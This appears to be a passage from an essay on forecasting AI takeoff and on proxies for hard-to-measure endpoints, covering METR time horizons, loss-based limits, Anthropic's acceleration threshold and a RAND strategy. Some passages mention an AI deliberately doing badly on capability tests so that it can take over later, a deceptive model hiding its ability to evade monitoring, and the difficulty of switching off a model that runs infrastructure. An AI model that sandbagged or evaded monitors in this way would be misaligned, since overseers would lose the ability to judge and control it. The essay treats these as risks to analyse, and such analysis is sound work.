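Cotra's eight years are much longer than the one year that Kokotajlo's median settings give for the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence, mostly because the milestones differ. Cotra expects AI research to go from parity to supremacy within a year, an interval much closer to the one Kokotajlo measures. The match isn't exact, since AI should reach parity in coding before parity in research as a whole, and superintelligence covers more than research. On Cotra's view, Kokotajlo's interval would probably be somewhat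 longer than a year but much shorter than eight.

Comparing Kokotajlo and Lifland is a cleaner test because they use the same model and the same two milestones. In a reply to a reader of the AI Futures Project's April revision, Lifland says their biggest disagreement about the period after the Automated Coder milestone is how fast AI's research taste will improve. Replacing Kokotajlo's figure with Lifland's lengthens the takeoff from 1 year to 1.75 years.

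They also disagreed about when the takeoff would start. Using Lifland's slightly slower trend in AI's abilities moves Kokotajlo's date for Automated Coder from June to October 2028. Also using Lifland's view of what the milestone requires moves it another 14 months, to within a month of Lifland's own date. They had agreed on the milestone's wording, but Kokotajlo thought an AI would qualify once it could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person a year, while Lifland's figure was 125 years. The figures differ partly because the two men count time differently when many people work on a task in parallel.

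| What varies | Shorter takeoff | Longer takeoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint, in the invented history | 4 months | 8 years | 24 |
| Endpoint, in Cotra's forecasts | About 3 years | About 8 years | About 2.7 |
| Research taste, with both milestones fixed | 1 year | 1.75 years | 1.75 |

The last row understates how much people disagree, because Kokotajlo and Lifland are colleagues who share a model. In December 2025, Lifland's uncertainty was wider than the difference between their estimates. He gave a 30% chance of a takeoff under one year and a 40% chance of three years or more. Accepting Tadepalli's objection could add years to an estimate.

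Forecasters sometimes change their minds about takeoff for reasons unrelated to how they define it. Paul Christiano used to be known for expecting a slow takeoff, in which world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause. A takeover that soon would leave no time for the four-year doubling.

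## What these endpoints make hard to measure

Even after a forecaster has chosen which endpoint to date, it is hard to tell whether an endpoint defined by its consequences has been reached. Better tests of AI would only partly solve this problem.

### Abilities that nobody has used

Whether a state has a decisive strategic advantage depends on what would happen if it tried to dominate the world, and whether AI is self-sufficient depends on what would happen if every human died. Nobody could reverse the effects of testing either one.

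Suppose a state has a plan to disable all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once. It wants to be 95% confident that the plan would work at least 95% of the time. If it had to rely on trials alone, it would need *n* successes in a row, with

0.95^*n* ≤ 0.05

The smallest *n* that satisfies this is 59. The state can test its missiles, sensors and cyberattacks separately as often as it likes, but it can attack the rival only once. It can also run a simulation thousands of times, but each run tests the programmers' assumptions about the rival.

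Testing each part of a plan separately can still rule an advantage out. If a state's plan depends on interceptors and they miss half the dummy warheads on a test range, the state doesn't have the advantage, however good its other systems are. Showing that an actor does have the advantage is much harder. A failed test is weaker evidence about an AI than about a weapon, because an AI that intended to take over later would have a reason to do badly on a test of whether it could.

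### Rivals that hide their progress

A company can't measure its own lead if its rivals have unreleased models. Suppose a company's public models are six months ahead of a rival's, and its unreleased models are three months further ahead. If the rival could be holding back anywhere from zero to six months of progress, the company's real lead is between three and nine months. For a capability that doubles every month, the company's best models could be anywhere from 8 to 512 times as capable as the rival's.

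Data from unreleased models have already changed one estimate of how much AI progress has sped up. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's public models alone could support the argument that progress had jumped once and then returned to its usual pace. Adding more internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times and made that argument untenable. Anthropic had agreed to let outsiders see those data, which a foreign military project would not do.

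### Endpoints that people recognize afterwards

People who pass the point of no return can't tell at the time whether a new government or a scientific discovery will undo the loss. After ten years without a recovery, they could be fairly sure that nothing would, but knowing this would then be of little use.

Even much milder thresholds can pass unnoticed. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered the models that Anthropic had on July 15, almost four months earlier. METR agreed with Anthropic that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If AI was improving twice as fast as before, those four months contained nearly eight months of progress at the old pace.

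### Bets that can't pay out

Prediction markets might offer an easy way to estimate when an endpoint will occur. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens, a price of 20 cents suggests that traders think the event has about a 20% chance. This works for benchmark scores and growth figures because somebody will publish them.

Prediction market prices are a poor measure of the risk of human extinction. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone, and can pay 95 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it doesn't. Normally the contract would be worth only 80 cents to this trader. But the trader gains 5 cents if people survive, and has no use for the 95 cents if they don't. Buying makes sense even for someone who is very worried, so you can infer almost nothing about the risk from the price.

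Contracts on the other endpoints need a judge who can rule by a fixed date. No judge could confirm that a state will keep its advantage indefinitely, as Coates's definition requires, and a state that had taken over the world could decide whether anyone got paid. Self-sufficient AI, which Cotra prefers to forecast, has a clearer test, but carrying it out would leave nobody to collect the payout. A market could instead pay out on what a named panel of experts concludes in 2035. The price would then be a forecast of the panel's opinion, which might be useful if the panel had good judgment.

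### Forecasts that change the outcome

A rival that believes it is running out of time may turn to sabotage or war, so announcing that an endpoint is near can prevent it. Suppose a state has a 60% chance of gaining a decisive advantage if nobody publishes a forecast. Each percentage point in a published forecast provokes enough resistance to lower the chance by half a point. If a forecaster announces a probability *p*, the true probability becomes

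0.6 − 0.5*p*

If publishing a forecast of 60% lowers the chance to 30%, the forecaster will probably look wrong. In this example, only a forecast of 40% would still be right after everyone had read it. Real reactions are less orderly, and publishing a forecast could also bring the endpoint closer by persuading competitors to spend more.

AI companies weigh these effects when they decide what to publish. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released figures on the company's training progress. He admitted that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand," but considered shared safety measures more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic was more guarded that month about its evidence that AI was speeding up its research.

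### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studying Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

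The public part of the evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it uses item response theory, a method that also lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. In a basic version,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model that scores 50% has an ability equal to the benchmark's difficulty. Because models and benchmarks share one scale, a model doesn't have to take every test.

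METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. These ratios compare index points gained per year, not growth in the models' power over the world, and they assume that a point means the same at the top of the scale as lower down.

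Estimating how much AI speeds up researchers takes several more assumptions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that computing power also contributes to progress, so software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace on its own. Software progress depends on both labor and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the boost to labor has to be the square of the boost to software, or four to nine times. Cotra settles on about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. That is close to the twelvefold boost that Anthropic's staff informally report, but squaring the software estimate magnifies any uncertainty in it.

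Outsiders can't check much of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgment on how well the redacted evidence supports them. METR took no payment for the work, which makes its judgment easier to trust.

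Full publication would not have settled the matter either. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about it. Invited investigators spent eleven weeks inside the company and still ended up with a range of 1.3 to 3, so a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to do better. Anyone dating the start of an intelligence explosion would have to work with a range at least that wide.

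### Seven answers about one threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra summarizes it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating that research. This test is far more exact than any definition of the point of no return, yet it produced different answers within four months.

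| Date in 2026 | Source of the judgment | Had Anthropic reached the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| July 15 | METR, looking back in November | Plausibly |
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Not yet |
| August | Private version of the same report | Probably not, but plausibly |
| Early November | Anthropic's share prospectus | It "may imminently" |
| November 6 | Cotra, after reading METR's assessment | Apparently yes |
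| November 9 | Anthropic's document on its Mythos 5.2 model | Not with this model, though this was uncertain |
| November 10 | Anthropic's amended prospectus | Yes, on expected progress |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports the two August answers. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In private, its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR used one of the private report's leading indicators to calculate that progress had sped up 1.97-fold. With the threshold at 2, a difference far smaller than the measurement error can change the answer.

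The condition about AI's contribution also makes it harder to tell whether the threshold has been reached. Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI's share of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would account for a speedup of about 1.7. Someone who reads the policy as requiring AI to cause the whole doubling could say that Anthropic hadn't reached the threshold, while Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it had.

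The November 10 answer rested on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on what Anthropic had observed from current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that this is compatible with the previous day's document, because the document concerns a single model and the answer concerns the direction of the company's research. A historian would still have to choose between them to date the event.

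A threshold is more useful if a company can act on what it expects instead of waiting for proof, but the date it is crossed then depends on when the company changes its mind. Outsiders can't check an expectation as they might check a test result, and here the company that made the judgment also wrote the policy and held the evidence. A government that treated a decisive strategic advantage as real once its advisers expected one would face the same trade-off. It would gain time to respond but might start a crisis over an advantage that never arrived.

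### What a good proxy needs

A proxy is something measurable that stands in for an endpoint that nobody can measure directly. A good one has to meet three criteria:

- **It is early.** It changes while people still have time to act.
- **It has a causal tie to the endpoint.** Whatever moves the proxy also helps to bring the endpoint about.
- **It is hard to game.** A company, a government or the AI itself can't easily move the proxy without changing what it stands for.

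Saturated benchmarks and figures for economic output do poorly on at least one of these. Several newer measures try to do better.

### METR's time horizon

METR gives the same tasks to skilled people and to AI models, and records how long the people take. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A simple curve for this is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

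where *t* is the task's length, *h* is the time horizon and *k* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 27 hours and *k* set to 1 for illustration, the model has an 80% chance on tasks of just under seven hours. For a 99% chance, the tasks can be only about 16 minutes long. The length refers to how long a person would need, and the model may finish much sooner.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued, the horizon would pass a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months, around autumn 2028. Checking that directly would require people to spend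 a year on each task, which is one reason such long horizons will be hard to measure.

AI does worse when success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless find that AI is improving at tasks that are hard to score. It isn't clear how far progress on checkable work carries over to these tasks. This matters for automating research, because it is hard to check whether a new line of research is a good choice.

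The time horizon is an early indicator with a plausible causal link to the automation of coding and AI research, but it leaves out power and control almost entirely. Suppose one company keeps a model with a 27-hour horizon in a sealed test environment, and another lets the same model run its data centers and payroll. The horizon is the same in both cases, but only the second company would find it hard to switch the model off. If a rival releases an equally good model the next day, the first company loses its lead while its model's horizon stays the same. Developers can also train models on tasks like METR's, although this is less effective if the test tasks are kept secret.

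### Limits based on perplexity

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next fragment of a text, so a lower figure is better. Developers usually report its logarithm, which they call the loss:

loss = −(average of ln *p*)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each fragment that actually came next. They measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and before reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results.

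Pachocki proposed on November 22 that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on this measure. No company would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI's behavior well enough. Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change as safeguards improved. They wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Their essay names no outside body to verify compliance.

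OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the right fragment of text rose from 37% to 47%. Nobody could have worked out from those percentages that AI would start proving new theorems, and Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit set at a loss of 0.70 would therefore be exact, but nobody could tell from it how dangerous a model with a lower loss would be.

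Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the disclosure, published Anthropic's own loss curve and explained that loss makes a poor limit by itself because it doesn't capture anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table uses figures from Kaplan's reply that appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The index is Anthropic's combined measure of capability.

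| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 is far more capable. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but is less capable than o1 and o3. A loss limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o1 and o3.

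Companies could also change their training data or the test format to alter their measured loss. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI might be equivalent to 0.85 at another company. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path."

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on pretraining. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did among the best such models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, progress that now takes a year would take about two. Ivanov treats this as the largest slowdown a limit could achieve, since companies that couldn't improve pretraining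 would put more effort into everything else, and isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies.

Halving the speed of progress would still be valuable if people used the extra time well. Loss is also a very early measure, because a company knows a model's loss before the model has learned to do most useful work. Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, how far AI speeds up AI research and how well a model can evade monitoring. The ability to evade monitoring is the most closely tied to loss of control, but it is also the easiest for a deceptive model to hide. Kaplan's post also raises the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the companies, which would at least make the figures harder for them to manipulate.

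### War games and removal tests

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, officials and experts respond to an invented crisis that is also a sign of progress toward transformative AI. Someone playing the National Security Advisor leads them as they work out what the situation means and what to do (Predd, Chessen and Smith, *Infinite Potential*, 2025).

Such a game can't show when an endpoint will arrive, because its designers have already decided what AI can do when it begins. It can show how long a group takes to agree that something important has happened, and which powers or plans the group finds it lacks. Both affect the point of no return. If ten groups in a row need three weeks to agree on a response, a government has some reason to think that a three-day crisis would be over before it acted. But the players know that nobody will die or lose an election, so they may agree more easily than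 real officials would.

Removal tests, which measure how far output falls without people or without AI, cannot be run on a whole economy, but companies could run small ones. A company could withdraw its AI from randomly chosen teams for two weeks, or let AI run a research project for a month without human help. Short tests make AI look more independent than it is, because a data center can run for weeks on equipment and spare parts that people supplied earlier. They can also make people look more dependent on AI than they would be once they had time to adjust.

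Asking staff to imagine the removal is easier but much less reliable. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Its reasons included the sample size, how Anthropic had framed the questions, and earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

| Proxy | Early | Tied to an endpoint | Hard to game |
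|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Yes | To automated coding and research, but hardly to power | Partly, if the tasks stay secret |
| Speed of progress inside a company | Fairly, for people with access | To an intelligence explosion, but not to who controls it | Partly, because the company supplies the data |
| Perplexity | Yes, the earliest | Weakly | No, unless companies share a test |
| War games | Yes | To how quickly people can respond | Partly, because designers choose the scenario |
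| Small removal tests | Often late | Strongly, to full automation and self-sufficiency | Fairly, if outsiders choose what to remove |

No proxy in the table does well on all three criteria. The removal tests have the strongest causal link, but they give clear results only once AI can do much of the work.

### Keeping options open

In September 2026 RAND published *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*, a strategy for a government that can't tell which path AI will take. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarizes its advice in issue 473 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, as spending money now to preserve "Freedom of Action" (Clark, 2026).

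RAND compares seven strategies. Three accept that advanced AI will exist. The United States could dominate its development, develop it jointly with other countries, including China, or prepare society for it through looser cooperation. Three others try to prevent advanced AI or survive it, through a global moratorium, threats against foreign projects, or protected settlements for the survivors of a disaster. The last is to accelerate development and rely on markets to make AI safe. Which strategy makes sense depends on five questions that nobody can yet answer.

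| Question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI close to being too dangerous to be worth the risk? | Buy time and build defenses | The case for faster development grows |
| Can people and AI coexist in a stable way? | Building advanced AI becomes more attractive | Restrain AI or find other ways to protect civilization |
| Can people cooperate to limit AI? | Cooperative strategies become possible | Only coercion could impose limits |
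| Can one actor gain a decisive strategic advantage? | The United States might act alone, if it expects to stay ahead | Nobody can use AI to dictate terms to the world |
| Can states suppress AI projects? | Threats against dangerous projects become credible | Some can press ahead while others hold back |

The strategy therefore has to allow for a decisive strategic advantage without knowing whether one is possible. RAND recommends measures that would help in many different scenarios, including better information about AI projects at home and abroad, technology to verify agreements, research on AI safety, security agencies that can adapt, and emergency plans.

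A government might pay for a system to verify a treaty before it knows whether there will be a treaty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system costs $10 billion and takes three years to build. There is a 30% chance that countries will agree to a treaty, and the system would be worth $100 billion if they do. Its expected value is therefore $30 billion, which is more than it costs, so it is worth building now. Waiting for an agreement would save the $10 billion in the other 70% of cases, but if the treaty had to take effect within two years, the system would be finished too late.

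Frelinger and Mueller give similar advice in their rideout strategy. Both approaches still require estimating dates, because options expire. A government that keeps a moratorium available eventually has to decide whether to use it, and after the point of no return it may no longer be able to. Pursuing one option can also undermine another. If the United States visibly prepares to dominate AI, China may conclude that joint development is no longer a serious offer.
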